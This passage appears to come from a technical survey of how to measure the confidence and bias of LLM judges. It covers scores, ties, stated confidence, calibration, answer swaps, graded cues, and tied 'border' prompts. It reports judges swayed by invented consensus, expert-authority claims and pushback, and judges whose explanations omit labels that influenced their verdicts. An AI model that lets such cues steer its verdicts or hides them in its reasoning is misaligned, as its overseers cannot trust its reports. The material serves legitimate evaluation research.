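With a correlation of 0.1, ten calls are worth about five independent ones.

Even perfect sampling can't show whether a consistent judge is right. In *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026), four judges checked 320 generated texts, such as performance reviews, against a list of yes-or-no criteria. Each judge did this 90 times at temperature zero. The verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time, but the reasons often didn't. When the question was whether a review had at most 200 words, the most common word count appeared in only about 19% of a judge's explanations. Only one count can be correct, so most of the counts were wrong. The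 verdict may still have been right, since 150 and 185 are both under the limit, but its consistency doesn't show that the judge could count. Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code for such checks.

A split count is ambiguous as well. If a judge answers SAFE in 70 runs out of 100, experts might be similarly divided on the item, or they might all agree and the judge might be unable to determine the answer. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) criticises the usual practice of averaging repeated calls for treating both cases as noise. To separate them, the paper fits a small regression to existing expert labels, which requires no further calls to the judge.

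## Asking the judge for a score, a tie or its own confidence

Asking the judge for a score, letting it declare a tie, or asking how sure it is takes fewer calls than sending a prompt a hundred times to estimate one probability. Any of these can reveal a shift that leaves the two-way verdict unchanged, and they work on every interface, but none of them is the verdict probability.

### Why a score can show more than a verdict

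Suppose a judge rates each answer on a continuous scale from 0 to 10 but writes only the nearest whole number, and a cue lowers every underlying rating by 0.3. If the ratings are spread evenly over the scale, about 120 of the written scores in a 400-answer test drop by one point, so the mean falls by 0.3. If the judge instead passed every answer rated above 6, only the verdicts on answers originally rated between 6 and 6.3 could change. There would be about 12 of these, and possibly none.

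More generally, let neighbouring scores be $w$ apart and let the cue lower every rating by a smaller amount $\delta$. Then

$$\text{share of scores that change} = \frac{\delta}{w}, \qquad \text{mean change} = -\frac{\delta}{w}\times w = -\delta$$

An average of coarse scores can therefore detect a shift much smaller than one step, as long as the underlying ratings don't bunch together.

A score, however, measures an answer's quality rather than the judge's confidence, and a judge may be certain that an answer deserves a 6. If scores fall when an irrelevant cue is added, that is evidence of bias, but no general formula converts a drop of 0.3 points into a change in verdict probability. The same limit applies to the 1-to-5 scores that Gupta and colleagues left unused.

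### Crowded scales and round numbers

In practice, judges bunch their scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) used 5,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. Twelve open judges scored each response individually, ten times at temperature 0.7. On a 1-to-10 scale, Qwen2.5-70B and Selene-1 gave even the rejected responses an average between 7 and 8.

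When scores crowd together, many pairs tie. The paper's agreement figures imply that, averaged over the judges, both responses got the same score in 53% of pairs on a 1-to-5 scale and 36% on a 1-to-10 scale. But the finer scale broke those ties almost at random, as the share of pairs ranked in line with GPT-4's preference rose by 9 percentage points and the share ranked against it rose by 8. Single scores are also unstable, since even the most consistent judges gave their own most common score only 70 to 80% of the time.

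A cue that makes a judge more lenient also cannot raise a score that is already at the maximum. When *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) had judges score solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10, Qwen3-235B mostly gave scores near 10, while two GPT-OSS judges used much of the scale. Some judges use very few values. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 15 scores to essays from the Thai bar exam, all of them either 3.5 or 7.5, so its scores were no more detailed than a two-way verdict.

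The end points of the scale also affect the scores. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini score the same responses on thirteen scales and converted the results to a range of 0 to 100. Of these scores, 14.2% differed by more than 10 points from those given on a 0-to-5 scale. In a further test, 16% moved that far on a scale from 6.0 to 7.0, but 81.5% did on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2. A tendency to give round numbers would explain this, because a top mark of 7 on the second scale converts to only 80 out of 100.

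Some of the movement is probably noise. Kim and colleagues report results for a scale from 0.74 to 1.48 in two tables. On Arena-Hard, that scale moved 28.8% of the scores by more than 10 points in one table and 13.8% in the other.

A bias test should therefore use the same ordinary scale with and without the cue, and check how many of its values the judge uses. The best scale for other purposes may be too coarse to show a small shift. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that judges agree best with people on a 0-to-5 scale, which has few steps.

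### Ties

A tie option gives a pairwise judge two thresholds instead of one, so an answer's verdict can change from a win to a tie before it becomes a loss. Radharapu and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B five options: a tie, and "slightly better" or "significantly better" for either answer.

Judges rarely use ties to express doubt. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) gave four judges the 419 LLMBar pairs in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two, and let them answer A, B or tie. Depending on the judge and language, they failed to pick the better answer in 10 to 28% of comparisons but called a tie in only 0.6 to 4.8%. When the two answers were an English text and its Chinese translation, the same judges called a tie 82 to 97.5% of the time. Reserving ties for equivalent answers is reasonable, because every LLMBar pair has a better answer, but it makes ties a weak measure of uncertainty.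 A separate "unsure" option might work better.

Allowing ties can still reveal a small change in a judge's verdicts. DeepSeek V4 Flash called 16 ties in 838 English comparisons and 40 when the text mixed languages. A forced choice between A and B could have hidden that change.

### Two ways to ask about confidence

A researcher can also ask the judge for its confidence as a number. "How likely is your answer to be correct?" is a clearer question than "How confident are you?" because it specifies what the number means, so the researcher can check the replies against labels. Neither question is about the verdict probability. For example, a judge that always picks the longer answer and is right 60% of the time should report a 60% chance of being correct, although its verdict probability is 100%. To ask about the verdict probability, the researcher would need a question such as "If you judged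 this pair 100 times, how often would you choose A?", and the judge may have no good basis for a reply.

Radharapu and colleagues used both wordings with four Llama judges. In one prompt, they asked the judge "how confident you are about your answer". In the other, they asked how likely its answer was to be correct and told it to express any doubts in its reasoning. The table gives the Kuiper statistic, for which lower values are better. To calculate it, they sorted the verdicts by confidence, kept a weighted running total of the gaps between confidence and correctness, and took the distance between the total's highest and lowest points.

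| Judge | Confident, 0–1 | Confident, 0–100 | Likely, with doubts, 0–1 | Likely, with doubts, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.199 | 0.178 | 0.148 | 0.145 |
| Llama 70B, trained to judge | 0.182 | 0.200 | 0.157 | 0.162 |
| Llama 8B | 0.263 | 0.203 | 0.188 | 0.143 |
| Llama 8B, trained to judge | 0.211 | 0.171 | 0.262 | 0.185 |

Asking for likelihood and doubts improved calibration for three of the four judges. The wording and the instruction changed together, so the experiment can't show which helped. The 0-to-100 scale did better than the 0-to-1 scale in six of eight comparisons.

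### Confidence before or after the verdict

The position of the number in the reply could matter, because a number written after the verdict "A" rates a choice the judge has already made. A judge that samples its verdicts might report 85 for A in one run and 85 for B in the next. To compare the two numbers, one has to express both as confidence in A, so that 85 for B becomes 15 for A.

For the judge to give its confidence before its verdict, the prompt has to name the answer that the number refers to, for instance by asking for the probability that A is better. The number then can't be a justification for a verdict already written, though the verdict may simply follow from the number.

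Studies of judges differ in whether they ask for the reasoning before or after the confidence, and none seems to have compared the two orders on the same judge. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) asked for the verdict, then the confidence, then an explanation. Radharapu and colleagues asked for the reasoning first, then the verdict, then the confidence. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) did not ask for a verdict, only for the probability that an answer was correct.

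### How well calibrated the numbers are

Tian and colleagues tested 14 judges on 350 JudgeBench pairs. They measured each judge's confidence by asking the judge to state it, by taking the share of ten calls that gave the most common verdict and, where possible, by reading token probabilities. The last three columns give the calibration error in percentage points.

| Judge | Accuracy when stating confidence | Stated confidence | Share of ten calls | Token probability |
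|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 12 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 18 | 35 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 26 | 35 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 39 | 47 | 45 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20% | 74 | 69 | 65 |

Stated confidence had a lower calibration error than the share of calls that returned the same verdict for nine of the 14 judges. Calibration error measures how well confidence matches correctness, not how consistently a judge gives a verdict, so this result doesn't show that stated confidence is a better measure of verdict probability.

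Some of the accuracies are suspiciously low: Mistral-Nemo was right 20% of the time and GPT-4.1-nano 27%, when guessing would be right half of the time. Either these judges systematically preferred wrong answers, or the scoring required more than one correct choice, such as picking the right answer in both orders. If the scoring is the reason, the errors in the table overstate overconfidence. Radharapu and colleagues also used JudgeBench, and their Llama 70B judge was right 64% of the time with a calibration error of 14.5 points, compared with 42% and 47 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama judge that Tian and colleagues tested.

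Tian and colleagues also propose a measure of their own, the TH-Score, because users mostly act on very high or very low confidence. By default, it covers only verdicts with a confidence above 90 or below 10:

$$\text{TH-Score} = \left(e^{\,\text{accuracy} - 0.5} - 1\right) \times \text{percentage of verdicts in those ranges}$$

For GPT-4.1, 38% of the verdicts were in those ranges and 83.5% of them were correct, which gives a score of 15.1, but the paper reports 7.55. Its scores are generally about half of what the formula gives. This doesn't change the ranking, but one of the paper's tables puts Qwen3-235B first and another puts DeepSeek-R1 first. In a bias test, the share of verdicts with confidence above 90 is useful on its own, because a verdict whose confidence drops from 95 to 85 is no longer counted.

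Their remedy for overconfidence is to show one model the verdicts, confidence and explanations of several judges and let it decide. With Qwen3-235B as that model, accuracy rose from 77% to 86% and calibration error fell from 12 points to 6. But a simple majority vote reached 80%, and only four of the twelve models tested in this role beat that. The ensemble is also a new judge, so its confidence doesn't measure how sure the original judge was.

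Newer models can do well at stating their confidence on ordinary questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, from arithmetic to the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid. Guessing and always stating 25% would earn a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a person with internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than the guessing baseline, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last at 0.367. Nearly all the confidences Flash-Lite stated were close to 25% or between 80 and 100%, so a moderate shift might not show in them.

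Judges seem to be worse at telling their correct verdicts from their incorrect ones. Radharapu and colleagues tested seven judges on JudgeBench. Depending on the judge, a correct verdict had a higher stated confidence than an incorrect one 47 to 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Good calibration can be a coincidence. In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) added answer options to factual questions, and GPT-4o's calibration error fell from 0.45 to 0.04. But its accuracy had risen from 35% to 73%, and the figures imply that its average stated confidence changed little, from roughly 80% to between 70% and 77%.

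### Correcting the numbers

If a judge is right only 70% of the time when it gives 90% confidence, one can fit a correction to labelled examples. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of the stated probability by a constant. Platt scaling fits two constants, $a$ and $b$, in $\text{logit}(q) = a\,\text{logit}(s) + b$, where $s$ is the stated probability and $q$ the corrected one.

Afrin and Shihab tested whether a correction fitted on one task works on another. Thirteen judges, all but one small open models, rated 40 answers in each of eight fields, including mathematics, summarisation and code. Fitting the correction in one field and testing it in another gives 56 combinations per judge. A second set of answers for eight of the judges brought the total to 1,176.

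In the 448 main combinations, Platt scaling fitted to another task made the Brier score worse 34% of the time, while temperature scaling fitted to 16 labels from the new task made it worse 9% of the time. These two approaches differ in both the method and the labels. Temperature scaling fitted to another task made the score worse only 13% of the time, so most of the difference probably comes from temperature scaling's simpler formula.

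The corrected numbers were still not very informative. The raw numbers had an average Brier score of 0.414, far worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always stating 50%. The best method brought the average to about 0.243, so it mostly toned down extreme claims. A researcher also couldn't easily predict when a correction would fail. The difference in accuracy between two tasks correlated only weakly with the change in Brier score after Platt scaling (0.25, and 0.09 on the second set of answers).

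Both formulas keep the numbers in the same order (as long as $a$ is positive), so neither can reveal a shift that isn't visible in the raw numbers. They can change how large a shift appears, and a correction fitted without a cue may fail once the cue is in the prompt.

### Whether decisions follow the number

Even a well-calibrated number may have little to do with what a model does. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, let models answer or abstain on difficult questions. A correct answer earned one point, abstaining earned nothing, and a wrong answer cost $\lambda$ points, which the prompt stated. With confidence $c$, an answer is worth $c - (1-c)\lambda$ on average, so a model should answer only if

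$$c \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

At a penalty of 10, the threshold is 91%, and at 100 it is 99%.

The models still answered almost every question. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark, GPT-5-nano's average stated confidence was 51% at penalties of 10 or more, but its decisions followed the rule only 19% of the time. Using software to apply the rule to the same stated confidences would have raised its penalty-adjusted score from −0.69 to almost zero. Telling models to base the decision on their confidence made hardly any difference.

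Stated confidence barely changed with the penalty either. The researchers count this as a failure, but confidence should stay the same because a penalty doesn't change how likely an answer is to be correct. The failure to abstain matters more for bias research. If a model's decisions can be inconsistent with its stated confidence, unchanged stated confidence is weak evidence that a cue has not affected the verdict probability. However, the experiment tested question answering, and judging may differ.

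### Does the number move when the verdict stays?

No published study seems to have added a bias cue and checked whether a judge's stated confidence moved on the items where its verdict stayed the same. The closest study is *ConfProBench* (Zhou, Chang and Wu, 2025), which had 14 models judge the individual steps of solutions to 1,200 science problems. It replaced words with synonyms, rearranged sentences or altered images without changing the meaning. Depending on the model, the stated confidence moved by more than 0.01 on 16% to 62% of the steps and by more than 0.2 on 0.04% to 9% of them.

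Those figures show that stated confidence can move, but they don't isolate shifts hidden behind an unchanged verdict. Zhou and colleagues counted steps with changed and unchanged verdicts together, and they compared single runs, so the figures also include ordinary noise between runs. They also measured confidence in whichever verdict the judge gave. If the judge's probability that a step was correct fell from 0.6 to 0.4, its verdict flipped but its confidence stayed at 0.6, so their measure recorded no change.

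Yin may already have data for a better test. The judges in that study reported a confidence with each verdict, both in English and in the altered versions, but Yin did not analyse these numbers because they are not comparable across models. Comparing each judge's confidence in English with its own confidence in the altered versions would avoid that problem.

A purpose-built experiment could call the judge four times per item, in random order, with the original prompt, an exact repeat, the prompt plus a cue, and the prompt plus a neutral sentence of the same length. Each time, the judge would give a verdict and the probability that A is better. It would give the probability before the verdict for half of the items and after it for the other half. Let $\hat s_i$ be the probability stated with the cue and $n_i$ the probability stated with the neutral sentence. The experiment would estimate the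 average of $\hat s_i - n_i$ over the items whose verdict was the same in all four calls. The exact repeat would show how much the stated probability varies when the prompt doesn't change. If $\hat s_i - n_i$ has a standard deviation of 10 points, about 90 such items are enough for the usual 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 3 points.

The analysis should also report the average over all items. A cue's largest effects tend to flip the verdict, so an average that leaves out flipped items understates the cue's average effect.

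Mild cues would suit this experiment best because they leave most verdicts unchanged. In the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, a claimed majority changed only 3 in 100 of Claude Haiku 5.5's verdicts, beyond the changes expected by chance. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a study of judges that inspect the work of AI agents, suggests ways to weaken a cue. A request to check for a fault swayed the judges much less than a claim that the fault was there, and an opinion from an earlier language-model judge swayed them less than one from a human expert. A cue in the middle of the agent's record had about half the effect of one in the system prompt.

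Finally, to check what the number means, the researcher should compare how it changes on some of the items with the confidence shift measured from token probabilities or repeated calls.

### When a cue changes both the verdict and the number

A judge's stated confidence is not an independent check on its verdict, because the same model writes both after reading the same prompt. Suppose a judge wrongly prefers A with a confidence of 70, and adding a claim that experts prefer A raises its confidence to 90. A researcher who compares the results with and without the claim can see the bias. But a company that sends verdicts with confidence below 80 to a human reviewer would no longer send this one.

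A cue could also flip the verdict without changing the stated confidence, so that 85 for B becomes 85 for A, and the biased reply would look as trustworthy as the original. Or the judge could keep writing its usual 95 while the probability of its verdict falls, so the stated number would not reveal the shift. Conversely, the mention of experts could lead the judge to write a higher number without choosing A any more often, and a researcher would report a confidence shift that never happened.

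Judges' explanations suggest that their self-reports can omit a cue that influenced their verdicts. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), judges favoured responses labelled "new" over those labelled "old", and "human" over "LLM", but never mentioned the labels in their explanations. Researchers who test whether a cue changes a judge's stated confidence should therefore check either result by running the judge repeatedly on a sample of the items and counting its verdicts.

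## Changing the input to find fragile verdicts

A researcher can also estimate a judge's confidence without asking about it, by changing something irrelevant in the input and checking whether the verdict changes. A verdict that flips when two answers are swapped was probably close to a tie, and the judge was probably more confident in one that stays the same.

How much an unchanged verdict tells us about the judge's confidence depends on how much the change to the input lowers that verdict's probability. Let $m_i$ be the log-odds of the judge's original verdict on item $i$, and suppose the change lowers them by $d_i$. A judge that always returns the more probable verdict flips when $d_i > m_i$. If $d_i = 1$ for every item, the verdicts that stay the same are exactly those that had a probability above 0.73. But if $d_i$ varies, a verdict with a probability of 0.60 can stay the same when $d_i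 = 0.3$, while one with a probability of 0.95 flips when $d_i = 3$. The method therefore relies on $d_i$ being about the same for all items, and verdicts alone rarely show whether it is.

### Swapping the answers

Suppose a judge prefers answer A on content by $c$ in log-odds, and whichever answer comes first gets a bonus of $b$. The log-odds of A are then $c+b$ when A comes first and $c-b$ when it comes second, so swapping the order changes the preferred answer only if $|c| < |b|$. This fits a finding by Shi and colleagues, cited in *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), that position bias is strongest when the answers are close in quality. But a judge with no position bias never changes its preferred answer under swapping, however close the answers are, so its stability is not evidence of confidence.

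Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, swapped the order of the answers in 534 JudgeBench pairs for four small open judges, and the preferred answer changed on 31 to 50% of the pairs. Noise explains little of this, because in a subset of 100 pairs, an exact repeat changed no verdicts, while a swap changed 19 to 47. In the original order, verdicts that flipped after the swap matched the benchmark's label 47 to 51% of the time. A rate near 50% is mostly to be expected, because the two verdicts on a flipped pair pick opposite answers and exactly one of them is right. The more informative result is that verdicts that survived the swap matched the label 60 to 69% of the time, so about a third of them were still wrong.

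Shaik and colleagues also tried to predict flips without the second call. They trained a probe on the judge's activations just before its verdict. Given one pair that flips and one that doesn't, the probe ranked the flipping pair as riskier 62 to 85% of the time, depending on the judge. A predictor that combined stated confidence, the scores of the verdict tokens, the answers' lengths and the judge's choice did so 51 to 78% of the time. The probes also worked on MT-Bench without retraining. But using them requires the judge's weights, so a researcher with only the text still has to swap the answers.

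A tie option makes swaps more informative. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave three judges 60 pairs of answers that differed in wording but met the same requirements.

| Judge | Same position both times | Same answer both times | Tie in one order only | Tie both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 | 27 | 1 | 0 |
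| Qwen2.5-32B | 5 | 0 | 21 | 34 |

The 21 pairs that Qwen2.5-32B called a tie in only one order are the most likely to be near a threshold. But Qwen2.5-14B chose the same answer in both orders for 27 pairs in which neither answer was meant to be better, so a verdict can stay the same after a swap without reflecting an intended difference in quality.

### Rewording the prompt

Rewording the instruction can also reveal fragile verdicts when the judge sees only one answer. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave 25 judges 880 items, each with two instructions that meant the same thing. One pair began "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They sent each instruction twice to compare the effect of rewording with that of repetition. Rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks, by far the most when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5.

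The share of verdicts that a change in the prompt alters, minus the share that repetition alters, is the excess. It has a useful property when there are two possible verdicts and the calls are independent. If $p_i$ and $\hat p_i$ are the verdict probabilities under the two wordings, and one averages the repetition rate over both, the expected excess is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i - p_i)^2$$

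This excess is the mean squared confidence shift, obtained from verdicts alone. It includes shifts too small to change which verdict is more probable, but it doesn't show their direction. If every probability moves by 0.10, the excess is only one percentage point. Detecting that would take roughly 2,000 items with four calls each if the verdict probabilities are near 0.9.

Noise can make a judge look less sensitive to wording than it is. If random errors reverse 20% of the verdicts, every confidence shift shrinks to 60% of its size and the excess to 36%. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret results where a judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time. In their tests, one judge seemed less sensitive to wording inside an agent program than when called directly, because its agreement with itself had fallen even further than its agreement across wordings.

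If a study rewords a judge's prompt without also rerunning the original, it is hard to tell whether the new wording or ordinary variation between runs changed the verdicts. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), 24 of 299 verdicts (8%) changed under a new prompt, and the study suggests that these were ambiguous cases. That may be right, but repetition alone can have a larger effect. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran an Arena-Hard judge with nothing altered, and 21.2% of the outcomes for individual prompts changed.

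A judge that labels everything SAFE would pass any rewording test. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) guards against this by combining changes that should not affect the verdict, such as new formatting, with changes that should flip it.

### Changing the examples

The prompt can also vary in the examples it contains. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, simulated several human annotators this way. They wrote five prompts for each item, each with five comparisons that a person had already labelled, and used a different annotator's labels in each prompt. If $E_j$ stands for the examples from annotator $j$, the confidence in the verdict on item $x$ is

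$$c(x) = \max_y \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p(y \mid x, E_j)$$

With $N = 5$, that takes five calls. The formula averages token probabilities, so a researcher who sees only verdicts would have to count votes instead. Five votes between two answers give only three possible confidence levels: 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

The aim is to predict whether people would agree with the verdict, not whether the judge would repeat it. The table shows GPT-4-turbo's calibration error on chatbot replies from AlpacaEval and on TL;DR, a set of summaries.

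| Source of confidence | AlpacaEval | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability from one prompt | 0.217 | 0.196 |
| Five prompts, examples with random labels | 0.113 | 0.079 |
| Five prompts, examples labelled by real annotators | 0.095 | 0.039 |

Random labels gave 85% of the improvement in calibration on AlpacaEval and 75% on TL;DR, so most of the gain came from adding and varying examples, not from imitating particular people. On TL;DR, real labels mattered more for telling right verdicts from wrong ones, which random labels hardly helped with.

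### Strengthening a cue until the verdict flips

A single change to the input shows only whether a verdict flips. A graded cue gives a finer measure, because the researcher can strengthen it step by step and record the strength at which the verdict flips. In two invented examples, the judge starts out preferring answer A, and the researcher then adds a claim that some share of readers prefer B, raising that share with each new prompt.

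| Claimed share for B | Why is the sky blue? | Which poem is better? |
|---|---|---|
| No claim | A | A |
| 55% | A | A |
| 65% | A | B |
| 75% | A | B |
| 85% | B | B |
| 95% | B | B |

The verdict on the sky seems to be the firmer one. But readers' opinions are reasonable evidence about a poem and poor evidence about physics, so the same claim may simply push harder on the poem. If a cue of strength $s$ lowers the log-odds by $k_i s$, the verdict flips at

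$$s_i^* = \frac{m_i}{k_i}$$

The flipping point measures confidence relative to the item's sensitivity to the cue, $k_i$, so it ranks items by confidence only if $k_i$ is about the same for all of them.

Comparing an item with itself avoids much of this problem. Suppose the sky verdict flips at 85% under the normal prompt and at 65% when the prompt also says that a famous model wrote B. Without the claimed majority, the verdict is A in both cases, so an ordinary test would show no effect of the famous name. The lower flipping point reveals a shift toward B, provided that the name doesn't also change how much weight the judge gives to the majority. At temperature zero, if a stronger claim never reverses a flip, a binary search can find the flipping point among seven strengths in three calls. A judge that samples its verdicts needs several calls at each strength tested.

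When a test changes the input in graded steps, the steps should differ only in the amount of change. *Jagged Judges* challenged nine judges after their verdicts with mild doubt, a counterargument, an appeal to expert authority or an invented consensus, listed here in order of supposed sophistication. The share of changed verdicts rose at every step in only two of the 14 tasks. When judges labelled replies from WildGuard as safe or unsafe, mild doubt changed 28% of the verdicts and a counterargument changed 18%.

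A judge's resistance to one kind of change is also a poor guide to its resistance to another. Repetition, random strings and order swaps changed only 2% of Claude 4.6 Opus's verdicts, the lowest rate of the nine judges, but the model was the fourth most easily persuaded under sustained pressure, at 44%. Direct pushback may measure how readily a judge gives in as much as how sure it was of its verdict.

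Padding is easier to vary by degree. *BabelJudge* (2026) has a severity setting that controls how many sentences of an answer are repeated at its end. Repetition makes the answer slightly worse, so a judge that starts to prefer the padded version is responding to length. The direction in which a verdict changes can matter too. *Grounded but Not Immune* separately measures how often a false claim turns a correct pass into a fail and how often it turns a correct fail into a pass.

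Another test varies the difference in quality between the two answers. Usami and colleagues wrote answers that met one to five more requirements than their rivals and looked for the smallest gap at which a judge picked the better answer 75% of the time. With a gap of one requirement, Llama-3.1-8B picked the better answer 61% of the time and Qwen2.5-32B 94%. A stricter prompt lowered Qwen's rate to 50% by turning correct verdicts into ties. A cue that favours the weaker answer should also raise the gap required to reach 75%, but the ten tasks in this experiment are too few to estimate that gap precisely.

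### Arguing for each option

A stronger test gives the judge a case for every possible verdict. Wagner, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Black-box Uncertainty Quantification Method for LLM-as-a-Judge*, first told the judge to assume that a given option was correct and to write reasons for it, and did this for each of the $n$ options. They then put each set of reasons back into the prompt as if the judge had reached it unprompted, and read the probability $p_{ij}$ of option $i$ after the case for option $j$. The score of an option is its average over all the cases:

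$$u_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} p_{ij}$$

A verdict counts as certain if its option is the only one with a score above a threshold. Suppose the judge gives SAFE a probability of 0.98 after reading the case for SAFE and 0.85 after reading the case for UNSAFE. SAFE's score is the average, 0.915, and the judge still strongly favors SAFE after reading the opposing case. If the second probability were 0.05, the judge would be following whichever case it had just read.

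Despite the title, the method needs token probabilities. It takes $n + n^2$ calls, which is 6 for two options and 30 for five. A verdict-only version could collect one verdict after each case and check whether the choice stays the same, for a total of $2n$ calls.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Llama-3-70B was right in 91% of the verdicts marked certain and 50% of the rest. On news summaries the figures were 26% and 24%, so the label barely separated right verdicts from wrong ones. Wagner and colleagues tuned the threshold for each dataset and model, which probably makes the results look better than they should. The method also makes a form of the equal-push assumption, that the model argues equally well for each option, when it may write a much better case for one than for another.

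### Finding inputs on the edge

A small change to the input has the most visible effect on near-tie items, which can be found from text alone. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) developed a method for finding them, which they use to check whether a provider has changed a model without announcing it. They look for "Border Inputs", prompts on which two or more tokens tie for the highest score.

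The search sends many very short prompts, often a single token, three times each at temperature zero and keeps every prompt that gives more than one first word. Rounding and small differences between server runs produce many ties in practice, though exact ties should almost never occur in theory. When two outputs are equally likely, all three calls agree a quarter of the time, so the search misses a quarter of such prompts. If the calls for a prompt stop as soon as two outputs differ, a limit of three requires the fewest calls on average per tied prompt found, unless more than 75% of the candidates are tied. That average is $4/f - 2/3$ calls, where $f$ is the share of candidates that are tied.

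To see why ties are so sensitive, take two leading tokens with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, and let a change in the model move the gap between their scores by a small amount $\delta$. The squared signal-to-noise ratio of one call, which determines how many calls a test needs, is then about

$$p(1-p)\left(\frac{\delta}{T}\right)^2$$

At a temperature of 0.1 and with $\delta = 0.1$, this value is 0.25 for an exact tie. If one token's score is higher by 1, it is 0.000045, about 5,500 times smaller. As the temperature approaches zero, the value grows without limit for a tie and shrinks to zero otherwise.

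The simplest test reports a change if an output turns up in only one of two samples, taken before and after the suspected change. With few new calls, it gives many false alarms. Chauvin and colleagues chose five prompts, with 50 reference calls and three new calls for each. If every prompt had two equally likely outputs, at least one would fail to show both in its three new calls about 76% of the time, even with an unchanged model. To compare detection methods, they needed a score whose threshold they could vary, so they used the total variation distance,

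$$\text{TV} = \tfrac12\sum_y |f_{\text{old}}(y) - f_{\text{new}}(y)|$$

where $f(y)$ is the share of calls that returned output $y$, and averaged it over the five prompts. If a changed model always gives one of the two former outputs, the average is 0.5. An unchanged model reaches 0.5 only if all five prompts give three matching outputs, which happens about once in a thousand tests.

They tested the method on nine open models they had altered by known amounts. It gave a changed model a higher distance than an unchanged one about 90% of the time, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The best text-only alternative reached 61% at that cost and needed $67 a year to reach 88%. By the same measure, the method detected a single step of fine-tuning, the smallest training change they tried, 87% of the time.

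They found at least one tied prompt for 102 of 131 commercial endpoints (each a model as served by one provider). They monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier list for 23 days and detected lasting changes in eight. The provider's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, the replacement of a Mistral model with a different one. The method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because they did not show the first word the model generated.

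### From a changed model to a cue

Chauvin and colleagues test whether a model has changed by keeping the prompts fixed. Their method must be altered in several ways to test for bias, which involves changing the prompt given to the same model.

The candidates have to be real judging items, and the output has to be the final verdict instead of the first word. The method then works on judges with hidden reasoning, but each call costs more. If the judge is evenly split on one item in eight, finding each such item takes about 31 calls. Showing the judge the same answer twice is not a shortcut, because the verdict can still be certain. When Usami and colleagues did this with ordinary text and allowed ties, all three judges in their small experiment called a tie every time.

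Almost any added sentence can change the verdict when two answers are nearly tied, so a changed verdict does not by itself show that a cue biased the judge. The researcher should use fresh calls to compare the cue with a neutral sentence, and check whether the verdicts move in the direction the cue favours.

The search may also have to be repeated for each judge. Chauvin and colleagues found that a prompt tied on one model was hardly more likely than other prompts to be tied on a different model (an odds ratio of 1.07, where 1 means no relationship). Real judging items may transfer between models better than these meaningless one-token prompts, since Lukassen and colleagues found that different judges tend to flip on the same items.

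Near ties make a cue easier to detect but exaggerate its average effect. Suppose a cue lowers the log-odds of SAFE by 0.5 on every item, and the judge samples at temperature 1.

| SAFE without the cue | SAFE with the cue | Confidence shift | Calls per condition to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.38 | −0.12 | about 250 |
| 0.95 | 0.92 | −0.03 | about 1,070 |

If 10% of the items start at 0.50 and the rest at 0.95, the average shift is −0.04, a third of the shift on the near ties. Testing only near ties could also understate the average shift if the cue mainly affects items on which the judge is confident. To estimate the average, the researcher also has to test a random sample of the remaining items and weight each group's average shift by its share of the whole set.

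## Using other models to estimate a judge's confidence

When a judge's token probabilities are unavailable, a researcher can use other models to estimate its confidence. They can send each item to a panel of judges and treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty, or run an open model on the same items and read its token probabilities. Both methods are fairly good at finding hard items but much less reliable for measuring how a cue affects one particular judge.

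### Disagreement in a panel

If seven of nine judges label a reply SAFE, the panel's vote share for SAFE is 0.78. Studies often summarise the split by its entropy, $-f\ln f-(1-f)\ln(1-f)$, where $f$ is the vote share. The entropy is zero when the panel is unanimous and largest when it splits evenly.

A panel's vote share measures how much its judges agree, not the probability that any one judge assigns to its verdict. Nine judges that never change their verdicts can still split five to four. If all nine give SAFE a probability of 0.55 and answer at temperature zero, the panel is unanimous even though every judge is close to a tie.

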